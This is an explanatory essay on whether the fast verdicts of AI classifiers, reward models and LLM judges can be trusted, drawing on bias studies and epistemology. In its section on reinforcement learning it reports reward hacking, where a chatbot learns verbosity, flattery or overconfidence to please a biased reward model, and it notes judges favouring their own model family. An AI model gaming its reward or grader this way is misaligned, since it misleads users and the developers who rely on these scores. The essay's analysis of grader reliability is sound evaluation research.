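# Trusting the Fast, Learned Verdicts of AI Classifiers and Graders

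## What is a fast learned verdict, and which AI systems give one?

AI classifiers and graders take an input and return a verdict on it. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A grader scores an answer that another AI system has written, or ranks several answers. Many of these systems give no written reasoning, and some that do may have reached the verdict before writing it. Either way, the verdict comes from a tendency the system acquired in training, not from a rule a programmer wrote. Philosophers have long asked when a person may rely on a judgement that comes without reasons. Computer scientists now face the same question about machines, with the advantage that they can examine a machine's internal computations.

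In a typical grading job, a language model receives a user's request and two answers, A and B, and must reply with the letter of the better one. Suppose one answer is twice as long as the other, and the model picks it without first writing an explanation, because the prompt did not ask for one. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran comparisons of this kind on twelve language models in seven languages and compared the results with human annotators' choices. On average, the models chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. When judging overall quality, the models chose the longer answer no more often than people did if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 percentage points more often if one answer was at least twice as long.

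Longer answers also differ in content, so these figures cannot show that length itself affected the verdicts. People like longer answers too, sometimes with good reason, because they contain more. Whether the model's choice is mistaken or sensible depends on how it reaches its verdict, which varies by type of system.

### From input to verdict

These systems are all neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers that govern each layer's computation, stay fixed after training. The network forms its verdict in its activations. When Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited activations in the middle layers of 41 graders, the final verdicts changed.

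A learned disposition is a tendency, fixed in a system's weights by training, to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input. A system can have a disposition without showing it, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. A grader with a bias towards long answers still has that bias when it compares two answers of equal length.

A classifier is the simplest case. An image classifier, for example, runs a photograph through its layers once and gives each category a score. The category with the highest score is the verdict. The classifier has no step in which it could write out reasoning.

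A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to give an answer a single score. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, engineers take a language model and attach a small final component, which converts the activations at the end of the text into one number, *r*. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person chose. The standard model of such choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

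P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. The formula doesn't include the reason for the choice, so an annotator who picked an answer for its accuracy supplies the same kind of data as one who picked it for its length. Once trained, the reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, usually without writing anything.

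A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate answers, with or without writing out its reasoning. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares a plain prompt, which asks only for the preference, with one that asks for concise reasoning first. Under the plain prompt, the judge works much like a classifier with two categories. The model assigns a score to each possible next word, and the verdict is whichever of "A" and "B" scores higher. Under the reasoning prompt, each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can in principle alter the verdict. A well-known judge prompt that Lambert reproduces asks for a short explanation before the verdict. It also tells the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers, which suggests that judges don't reliably do so unprompted.

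A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before its final answer. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models of this type as judges. Each judge writes a step-by-step evaluation of two answers and then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The training reward was +2.0 if the scores put the answers in the same order as the reference labels and −1.5 if they did not, with smaller amounts for closeness to the reference scores and for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. A judge trained this way learns to write reasoning that ends in the right scores, but that reasoning may or may not produce the scores.

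A fast verdict is the verdict, right or wrong, that a system gives, or is already set to give, before it writes any reasoning. Every verdict of an ordinary classifier is fast, and so is every score from a standard reward model. Whether a language-model judge gives a fast verdict depends on the prompt. A reasoning model's fast verdict, if it has one, never appears in the output. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, asked for verdicts within ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and had to leave out the models that always reason first, because these spent all ten on reasoning. For such models, researchers have to look for an early verdict in the activations. Activations may contain information about a verdict before it is given. *Will the Judge Flip* (2026) reports that, in four judges, activations from before the verdict predict whether it will flip when the two answers change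 places. This does not show that the judges use that information.

### Fast verdicts and shortcuts

Speed alone is no reason to distrust a verdict. An image classifier recognises a cat in one pass through its layers, using a learned disposition, and is usually right. People do something similar at a glance.

Graders can also be both fast and accurate. Laddha and colleagues had small language models mark solutions to test problems as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer provided. Limited to ten tokens and writing no reasoning, the best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of 64,824 cases. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, the same model scored 87.17%. This pattern did not hold for every model, as a judge with only a billion weights improved from 43.15% to 65.53% when it could reason. The task also suits fast grading because the judge often only has to match a final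 answer against the reference. The top judges scored 92–97% on mathematics but 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

A classifier can go wrong by learning a shortcut, which is a decision rule based on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make reasonably good predictions from the hospital alone while learning little about pneumonia.

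The metal token is a cue, a feature of the input that has no bearing on the right verdict. For a grader, the order of the answers is a very clear cue, since swapping two answers makes neither better. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, the judges picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%.

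Length is a less clear case. Extra words sometimes make an answer better, and a grader should then score it higher. Length is a shortcut when the grader still favors longer answers that are no better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among those that annotators chose, so a grader could learn this shortcut from the data.

A shortcut and a sound rule can run at the same speed and give the same verdicts on ordinary inputs, so only an unusual input distinguishes them. Geirhos and colleagues explain that standard image networks rely heavily on surface texture and largely ignore overall shape. This does no harm on normal photographs of cats, because cat-shaped things have cat fur. But if the image shows a cat with an elephant's skin, such a network classifies it as an elephant.

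Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a test of graders on unusual inputs. It includes 319 pairs of answers in which one follows the user's instruction and the other departs from it but often looks more polished. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 judges on these pairs, took the verdicts directly from the judges' output scores, and averaged over both answer orders to cancel any preference for position. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. On easy pairs, the median for the same judges was 89%. The judges were equally fast on both sets, but the sets differed in whether the better answer also looked better. The low agreement on LLMBar does not show how often judges err in everyday use, because Zeng and colleagues selected most of the pairs for having misled judges built on ChatGPT.

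### Clever Hans

The standard example of success for the wrong reason is Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin in 1904 by a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten. Hans appeared to count, calculate and read, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. His book *Clever Hans* reports that 90 to 100% of the horse's responses were correct when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking, and when the taps reached the right number they jerked their heads up by a tiny amount without knowing it, which was Hans's cue to stop tapping.

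A reward model can succeed in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer and a right answer of around 180 words each, plus a padded version of the right answer of nearly 480 words. An older model did no better than chance at telling right from wrong when the answers were similar in length, but it preferred the padded right answer to the wrong one at a high rate. Anyone who tested it only on the padded answers would have concluded that it could check arithmetic. Several newer models, trained on data curated by their makers to counter a preference for long answers, penalised length instead and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one.

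### Three questions about one verdict

Discussions of whether an AI verdict is "trustworthy" tend to confuse three questions: whether the verdict is correct, whether the system has good grounds for it, and whether a person who relies on it has good grounds for doing so. The case of Hans shows that these questions can have different answers. The horse's answers were mostly correct, but his grounds for them had nothing to do with arithmetic. A spectator who had watched dozens of right answers had fair reason to expect another, except when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst's book let readers tell these two situations apart, which gave them better grounds for deciding when to rely on Hans, although the horse himself had not changed.

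Correctness is harder to define for graders than for arithmetic, because the usual standard is a person's choice and people disagree. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 66% and 63% in two widely used collections of comparisons. Experts reached 94% agreement on the pairs Zeng and colleagues built so that one answer was objectively better. When a study counts a judge's verdict as wrong, the verdict may only differ from one annotator's choice.

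A good score does not establish whether the system has grounds for its verdicts. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the shortcut paper, distinguishes performing well on a dataset from having an ability, and the older reward model performed well without having the ability. Theories of justification differ on whether a system that offers no reasons can have grounds at all.

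A person's reasons for relying on a verdict depend on what they know about the system and the case at hand. Phi-4's record is a fair reason to accept its quick marking of mathematics against a reference answer, but a much weaker reason to let it choose between two essays.

Often no person looks at the individual verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, the chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. If the reward model overrates length, the chatbot can learn to be long-winded. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Fein and colleagues list it as a possible source of overconfidence and flattery in language models too. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers, so one faulty disposition can cause errors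 in several places.

Language-model judges supply many of the benchmark scores that developers use to compare models. Mikhailov and colleagues examined twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. In nine of them, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. Adding more judges did not help much in this study, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the human annotators, and a majority vote among them did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

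## Can a verdict given without reasons justify a belief?

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, which is different from the belief being true. A careful doctor's diagnosis, for example, can be justified and still turn out wrong. Philosophers usually call a judgement that comes without reasons an intuition, and they disagree about what intuitions are and whether having one can justify a belief. Both disputes matter for classifiers and graders. If a fast verdict is a kind of intuition, the arguments for and against trusting intuitions apply to it, but if it is more like a thermometer reading, other arguments apply.

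### Is a fast verdict an intuition?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) starts with examples such as the claim that a square cannot have five sides. This claim simply seems true to most people who consider it. Philosophers have explained this by treating intuitions as beliefs, as dispositions to believe, or as a distinct mental state.

David Lewis wrote that intuitions "are simply opinions". A narrower version of this view, popular among psychologists, counts as intuitions only the beliefs that a person forms without consciously inferring them from other beliefs. But people can have an intuition without believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a person who has worked out which of the attractive claims in a paradox is false may still find it attractive.

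Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, bases a general account on this gap, distinguishing intuitive appearance from intuitive judgement. In the café wall illusion, parallel grey lines look tilted. One person glances at the picture and answers that the lines are not parallel. Another suspects a trick, compares each line with the next, and answers that they are parallel. The lines still look tilted to both people, but only the first judges them as they appear.

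An image classifier has no such gap, because no later step can overrule its verdict. A network may not have beliefs at all, but the verdict plays the part of one, because whatever happens next depends on it. A language-model judge that reasons before answering could be different. Suppose its activations favour answer A before it writes anything, but its final reply is B. The early leaning then resembles how the lines look to the person who has checked them.

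Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that make certain beliefs attractive. A learned disposition seems to fit this account, but the account is too broad. Someone who would believe that a dog is nearby if they turned round and looked is disposed to believe it, but this disposition is not an intuition. Ernest Sosa therefore restricted the account to dispositions to believe a claim merely on the basis of understanding it. A network that detects pneumonia from a metal token on the X-ray would fail this test, whatever understanding amounts to in a network. George Bealer objected that someone can have even this restricted disposition without having an intuition at the time, as when a driver is busy with heavy traffic. A grader's lasting disposition likewise differs from its verdict on a particular input.

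Bealer holds that an intuition is a conscious episode in which something seems true. His example is one of de Morgan's laws, rules of logic such as the one that turns "not both p and q" into "either not p or not q". The law may at first seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it just seems true. Timothy Williamson replied that he finds no such state in himself, only a conscious inclination to believe. On Bealer's account, a network has intuitions only if it is conscious, and neither its accuracy nor its activations settle whether it is.

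So a fast verdict meets some of the requirements of the belief and disposition accounts, but it fits the third account only if we make a large assumption about machine consciousness. The encyclopedia entry also excludes the hunches of experienced nurses and firefighters as a separate kind of state, though such trained expertise is probably the closer human parallel to a trained grader.

### Reasons, appearances and track records

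A theory of justification has implications for both the system, if it has beliefs, and the person who reads its verdict and believes it.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) gives the standard division between internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that people are justified only if they can consciously access and articulate their reasons. Externalists accept that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can fully explain how it works. The best-known argument against externalism is a story by Laurence BonJour (retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). A man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or feeling. BonJour thought it obvious that Norman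 is not justified, however reliable his power.

If BonJour is right, an image classifier has no justification for its verdicts, because it has no access to reasons. A user who sees the verdict "pneumonia" and knows nothing about the system is in Norman's position too. But users can have reasons that the system lacks, such as test results. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that an accurate model's output is evidence, so believing it can fit a user's evidence when nothing conflicts with it. An internalist can therefore deny that the classifier is justified and accept that its user is.

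Other philosophers hold that the way things seem gives some justification by default. Nagel (2007), in *Epistemic Intuitions*, reports that many who study knowledge treat intuitions as provisional evidence that other information can override. In an example she takes from Rudolf Carnap, the same room seems warmer to someone coming in from a snowstorm than to someone coming from a sauna, and people learn to rely on the thermometer.

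Robert Cummins argued that nobody should trust intuition until an independent source has shown it to be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition replies that this demand leads to a regress if it applies to everything, since each check relies on a source that needs its own check. Some sources therefore have to be trusted by default. The entry grants, however, that the demand is quite plausible for scientific instruments, and a grader is an instrument to its user. When the screen shows "A", the way things seem to the user justifies believing that the screen shows "A". It justifies believing that answer A is better only if the user has read both answers and A also seems better to them. Graders are also far easier to check than philosophical intuitions, because a developer can compare a grader's verdicts with an answer key, and there is no such key for whether an imaginary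 person in a thought experiment has knowledge.

Default justification is easily lost to a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Even philosophers who don't think justification requires reliability typically accept that good evidence of unreliability is a defeater. A biased training history may provide such evidence.

Alvin Goldman's theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief can be justified even if the believer has no access to reasons for it. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) he observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to produce error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning tend to produce truth. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The required share of true beliefs is vague, but it can be less than 100% and must be well above 50%. The believer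 need not know that the process is reliable.

On Goldman's view, a network's fast verdict could be justified without reasons if it counts as a belief. The user forms a belief by reading the output and accepting it, and that process is as reliable as the system is accurate. Reliabilists disagree about whether to measure accuracy by the system's actual record or by its propensity to be right, which also covers cases that could arise but haven't. A system that relies on a shortcut can have an excellent record but do poorly in those other cases.

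Reliabilists have several answers to the story of Norman. Goldman later suggested that people carry mental lists of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles things on the disapproved list, so readers judge Norman unjustified even though his power works in the story. Jack Lyons conceded more, arguing that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system. Such a system works without any reasoning the person can observe, and it develops through a mixture of learning and innate constraints. Readers of BonJour's story are led to assume that Norman's power appeared from nowhere, in which case it would not qualify. A trained network has rough counterparts of both learning and innate constraints, since its weights are learned and its architecture limits what it can learn, but Lyons was writing about minds.

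The encyclopedia's entry on reliabilism also describes a puzzle that applies to testing graders. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, though she has no prior reason to think it accurate. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. One diagnosis of her mistake is that her method could never have produced evidence against the gauge. A developer who scores a judge against labels that the same judge produced makes the same mistake. Labels from a second judge help only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's, and the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues compared tended to be wrong on the same cases.

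### Trusting an opaque algorithm

The philosopher Juan Durán has adapted Goldman's theory to computers under the name computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) starts from the premise that many algorithms are opaque, meaning that no person can work through all the steps from input to output. Durán proposes that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, one that gives true outputs most of the time. He offers this as an alternative to transparency, which would justify the belief by showing how the algorithm arrived at the output. People can assess reliability from outside the algorithm, using what he calls reliability indicators. He compares this with trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics used to build it, the skill of the observer, and a scientific community able to accept or reject what the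 observer reports.

Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

- technical performance, including error rates, tolerance of changed conditions, and validation against independent data;
- scientific practice, meaning how well the algorithm puts sound concepts and expert knowledge to use;
- social scrutiny, such as replication, debate and testing by outsiders.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), a more recent statement of the theory, treats reliability as a matter of degree that depends on the particular task and context. No single indicator is enough. The paper's list includes validation on outside data, stress tests for foreseeable changes, the relevance of the features the system uses, and separate results for subgroups, since a good overall score can hide failures in one subgroup.

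Taken literally, Durán's definition counts even a user who has never heard of any indicator as justified, as long as the algorithm happens to be reliable. That user is in the same position as Norman. In practice, though, Durán treats identifying indicators as the way to justify trust. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* is stricter, holding that people with a stake in a system cannot simply assume its results are correct and must justify their disposition to believe them.

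Durán's main illustration is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation of the two classes. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result did not come from overfitting to quirks of the training examples. Durán argues that the outputs are still unjustified, because nothing in the network connects faces to what law, psychology or social science has established about crime, and because researchers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

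The example doesn't fit the definition well. If the network classified most people correctly wherever anyone used it, it would be reliable by Durán's own standard, with or without a theory of crime. He must also claim that accuracy on these photographs is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere, and he says something close to this in a note, where he doubts that the result would hold on larger and more diverse data. The example then shows only that, for graders as well as for this network, a test score is weaker evidence of reliability when nobody can say why the features the system uses should go with the right answer.

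Paul Humphreys also objects that one grave error can destroy trust in an algorithm without noticeably changing its error rate. For example, a face-matching system that has correctly identified hundreds of suspects might place one innocent person at a crime scene. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors come from faulty indicators. An indicator may be inadequate to new conditions, as when people started wearing surgical masks and face-recognition systems had to process faces unlike those they were designed for. It may be the wrong indicator, as when Wu and Zhang used accuracy in place of a theory of crime. Or it may be missing. The drug-monitoring system NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility nobody had considered when judging the system reliable.

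Durán also suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. A random fault is unlikely to produce the same grave error twice, so a repeated error probably has a systematic cause. A learned shortcut is one such cause, since the weights stay the same between runs.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) doubts that outside indicators are enough on their own. It argues that computational reliabilism will remain inadequate for rigorous science unless it confronts opacity directly, by taking in information about the nature and source of a model's errors. Researchers do not need full transparency, but they need to know enough about the conditions in which errors occur to filter the outputs. The masks and the pets support this point, because in both cases the useful information was about what the system was responding to, which a record of past success did not show.

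### Why reliability may fall short of knowledge

Vandenburgh accepts that a reliable model can justify belief, but he thinks trust requires more, namely that users be in a position to know that the outputs are correct.

Vandenburgh's central case follows work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021). A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients without Covid come from a US National Institutes of Health collection, and those of patients with Covid come from a collection on GitHub. The model does extremely well in testing but less well on X-rays from elsewhere, because it has learned to use differences between the collections that have nothing to do with Covid, such as how much space is visible above the patient's shoulders. A method for estimating which parts of an image affected the model's output identifies areas outside the lungs. Vandenburgh then supposes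 that the model is nevertheless reliable in practice, and asks whether a doctor who believes its correct verdict knows that the patient has Covid.

He thinks not, and his argument draws on a point Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose a clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone looks at it at 8:14. They have good reason to believe the time it shows, and they are right, but only by luck. The doctor seems to be in a similar position, because the correct verdict depended partly on how the patient was standing.

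Vandenburgh notes that the cases differ. Reading clocks is a good method that meets with bad luck in the surroundings, whereas the Covid model's method itself depends on luck. He therefore adds a comparison with purely statistical evidence. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus would be right more often than not, yet most people think a court should not hold the company liable, because its share of the traffic has no direct bearing on this crash. Some models are accurate for equally unhelpful reasons. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its outputs have no connection with the disease.

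To say what is missing, Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers spell this out with possible worlds, or ways things might have been. Let *w* be the actual situation and *d* a measure of how much two situations differ. A belief that *p* is safe in *w* if *p* is true in every situation *w*′ in which the person still believes *p* and

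d(w, w′) < ε,

where ε marks the limit of what counts as similar. The belief about the time is unsafe because a minute later the clock would still have shown 8:14. The belief about the bus is unsafe because another company's bus could have crashed and left the evidence unchanged. And the doctor's belief is unsafe if a healthy patient in the same position would have received the same verdict.

Experimenters can test the last of these. Vandenburgh reports that DeGrave and colleagues generated images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and that the model did worse on them. The same method works for a classifier that uses the background to tell gulls from warblers. An experimenter could keep the water, replace the gull with a warbler, and see whether the verdict is still "gull".

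The measure *d* is hard to choose. The obvious choice, the difference between pixel values, gives the wrong results. The pixels change a lot if a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, though the situation is still similar. And if a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images have identical pixels but the situations are very different. Vandenburgh leaves the choice of measure to philosophical judgement, so people who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about whether a verdict is safe.

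A verdict can be safe even if an irrelevant input affects the calculation behind it. Vandenburgh describes a model that must report whether *x* is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant input *y*, also 0 or 1. The model computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, so the answer is always right. A trace of an irrelevant cue in a network's activations is therefore only a warning sign, and the verdict may still be safe.

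A model's verdict can give us knowledge even if some conceivable trick would fool the model. Visitors to a zoo can know that they are looking at zebras even though someone could have disguised some mules. Deception undermines knowledge only where it could easily happen. By the same reasoning, a change of surroundings can remove knowledge. If a model mistakes SARS, another respiratory disease, for Covid, this flaw hardly matters where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the model's correct Covid verdicts become unsafe, because each patient it correctly diagnoses could easily have had SARS instead.

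The weakest part of Vandenburgh's argument is probably the step from knowledge to trust, which relies on the principle that people should believe, and act on, only what they know. That principle is persuasive for a court, or for a doctor about to stop looking for other causes of an illness. It is much less persuasive for a developer who uses a grader to discard the worst tenth of a million training examples, because the developer needs most of the verdicts to be right but does not need to know that any particular one is.

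### Reliable over which inputs?

Under reliabilism, a belief's justification depends on the success rate of the process that produced it, which raises the problem of how to classify that process. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman named Smith who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only the types of process they belong to can have success rates. But they belong to many types at once, including forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid object (here, a window). The success rates of these types differ widely, so reliabilism gives no result for Smith until someone specifies which type counts.

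Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, so that philosophers can't pick whichever type gives the answer they want. It must give plausible results. And it must not bring in another theory of justification under a different name, for instance by counting "belief based on adequate evidence" as one of the types. They judged the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

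Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. Hospital A supplies 9,000 of them, and the classifier gets 95% of these right. Hospital B supplies the other 1,000, and the classifier gets 60% of these right. At B, it reports pneumonia in 450 patients, of whom 75 have it, and no pneumonia in the other 550, of whom 525 are free of it. If a doctor at B believes a report of pneumonia, how reliable is the process behind that belief?

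| Type of process | Correct verdicts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Believing this classifier | 9,150 of 10,000 | 91.5% |
| Believing this classifier at hospital B | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Believing its reports of pneumonia at hospital B | 75 of 450 | 16.7% |
| Believing its all-clears at hospital B | 525 of 550 | 95.5% |

The doctor's belief belongs to each of the first three types, and it looks well justified under one description and badly unjustified under another.

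Some philosophers would describe the process that produced a belief as people ordinarily do. Martin Jönsson found in experiments that people largely agree when they describe how someone arrived at a belief. They would presumably say that the doctor believes the verdict because the computer said so. That description selects the 91.5% figure and hides the problem at hospital B. Lyons prefers to classify a process by its algorithm and every factor that affects how it runs, as lighting affects vision. If the classifier responds to marks left by hospital B's scanner, those marks belong in the description and the lower figures apply. This seems the better answer for the doctor, but it requires knowing what affects the verdict, and computational reliabilism was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

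Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that AI systems make the problem acute because almost all of them are unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. He cites a test in which an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of all possible poses, labelling a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, for example. If every possible input counted, no one could form a justified belief from such a system, and Buijsman thinks people plainly can. On most existing accounts, describing the process more precisely doesn't help, because the user's evidence is always just that the system gave this output. He proposes measuring reliability only over cases where the belief has the same content as the actual belief and the input is similar to the actual input. For the doctor at hospital B, that suggests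 using the 16.7% figure.

This brings reliabilism close to the safety condition. Both now concern similar inputs that receive the same verdict, but Buijsman requires most of those verdicts to be right, while Vandenburgh requires all of them to be. Both also depend on what counts as similar. If the range of inputs is too wide, the average hides the success rate at hospital B. If the range includes only the single case, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, and a belief is justified exactly when it is right.

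Durán accepts that some algorithms are only locally reliable. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reports suggest IBM exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure of correctness, since they may follow different customs, but a hospital in Seoul still could not have relied on the American results.

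### Does a wrong feature matter if the answers are right?

Reliabilists can reply to the Covid case that a model's use of the wrong feature matters only if it lowers accuracy in practice, a reply Vandenburgh credits to Mishra (2021). Methods for identifying the features a network uses can mislead, but people can measure accuracy. The example with *x* and *y* supports the reply, since the irrelevant input there does no harm. Similarly, if the space above the shoulders always correlated with Covid in every hospital, a model that used it would not mislead anyone.

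But accuracy in practice is rarely known in advance. The hospital in Vandenburgh's story had excellent test results because its test images contained the same accidental difference as its training images. If its staff had known which feature the model used, they could have predicted where it would fail. So reliabilists have good reason to care which features a model uses, as evidence of how well its success rate will hold in new cases. Ferrario and colleagues list the relevance of features among their indicators for this kind of reason.

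The remaining dispute is about models that use a wrong feature whose link with the right answer is certain to last. A reliabilist would say that users of such a model have justified beliefs. Vandenburgh could agree, but add that they still lack knowledge. His point also has moral force for decisions about individual people, since a patient can reasonably object to a diagnosis that depended on posture, even if it was correct. Reliability seems enough when a verdict is one of thousands and nobody acts on it individually.

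Reward models also give thousands of verdicts, but they are an exception because training with a reward model changes the answers it has to score. Vandenburgh mentions a related effect in people, who change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works. Longer answers may have tended to be better when developers tested the reward model, but that can stop being true once training with it has taught a chatbot to be long-winded. An accuracy figure from before training is therefore not enough to establish whether the verdicts are reliable afterwards.

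### What a fast verdict would have to pass

Each theory sets a condition that evidence can show a fast verdict to meet or to fail.

- For an internalist, users must be able to give reasons for relying on this verdict, such as error rates on cases of the same kind. The system itself qualifies only if it can report what actually led to the verdict, so an experiment showing that its stated reasons had no influence would count against it.
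- If appearances justify by default, users must have examined the case themselves and found that the verdict seems right. They must also have no good evidence that their own impression, or the system's verdict, is unreliable in such cases.
- For a reliabilist who follows Buijsman, the system must be right well over half the time on similar inputs that receive the same verdict. The labels used to check this must come from a source that doesn't share the system's errors.
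- For a computational reliabilist, the system needs several indicators for the task at hand, including validation on outside data, results for subgroups, and some reason to think that the features it uses are relevant. A sharp drop in accuracy at a new site would weaken the case.
- Under the safety condition, the verdict must change when the right answer changes and the cue stays the same. A model that still reports Covid after an experimenter has swapped in healthy lungs fails.

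Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model that picked out right answers in mathematics only when they were padded. A reliabilist who counted only pairs in which the right answer was padded could accept the model's verdicts on them as reliable. But its correct verdicts on those pairs were still unsafe, because it would probably have preferred a padded wrong answer too.

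## How does training on biased data produce a shortcut?

Training fits a reward model's scores to the choices annotators made, so if they mostly chose the longer answer, a preference for length will fit most of the data. The same can happen with any feature that correlates with the right verdict in training. Whether relying on the feature is a shortcut depends partly on what the developers wanted the system to judge.

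### What counts as a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) formally defines a shortcut. Its running example is a classifier that sorts bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The classifier could use many features of each photograph, such as wing colour and background, but only some are relevant, meaning that they matter for solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the right label and any other feature is spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation instead of the relevant features.

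Which features are relevant depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the data alone. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background is a spurious feature for someone who wants to identify birds by their bodies. For someone who wants to classify habitats, the background is relevant and the bird is spurious. Similarly, length is irrelevant to whether a proof is correct, but relevant if the user asked for two pages.

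On this definition, whether a correlation is spurious doesn't depend on how strong it is. A model that used the background would be taking a shortcut even if every waterbird in the world sat on water and the shortcut never caused an error.

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection introduces, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The Covid X-rays that came from two different collections are an example of the second kind. A set of answer pairs could contain both kinds. Thorough answers tend to be longer everywhere, but if most pairs compare a strong, wordy chatbot with a weak, terse one, length will predict quality better in that dataset than elsewhere.

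Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by where they work. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The possible decision rules form four nested sets:

1. All rules, including useless ones such as "star if any pixel is white".
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these fail on new pictures from the same source, because they depend on accidents of the training examples.
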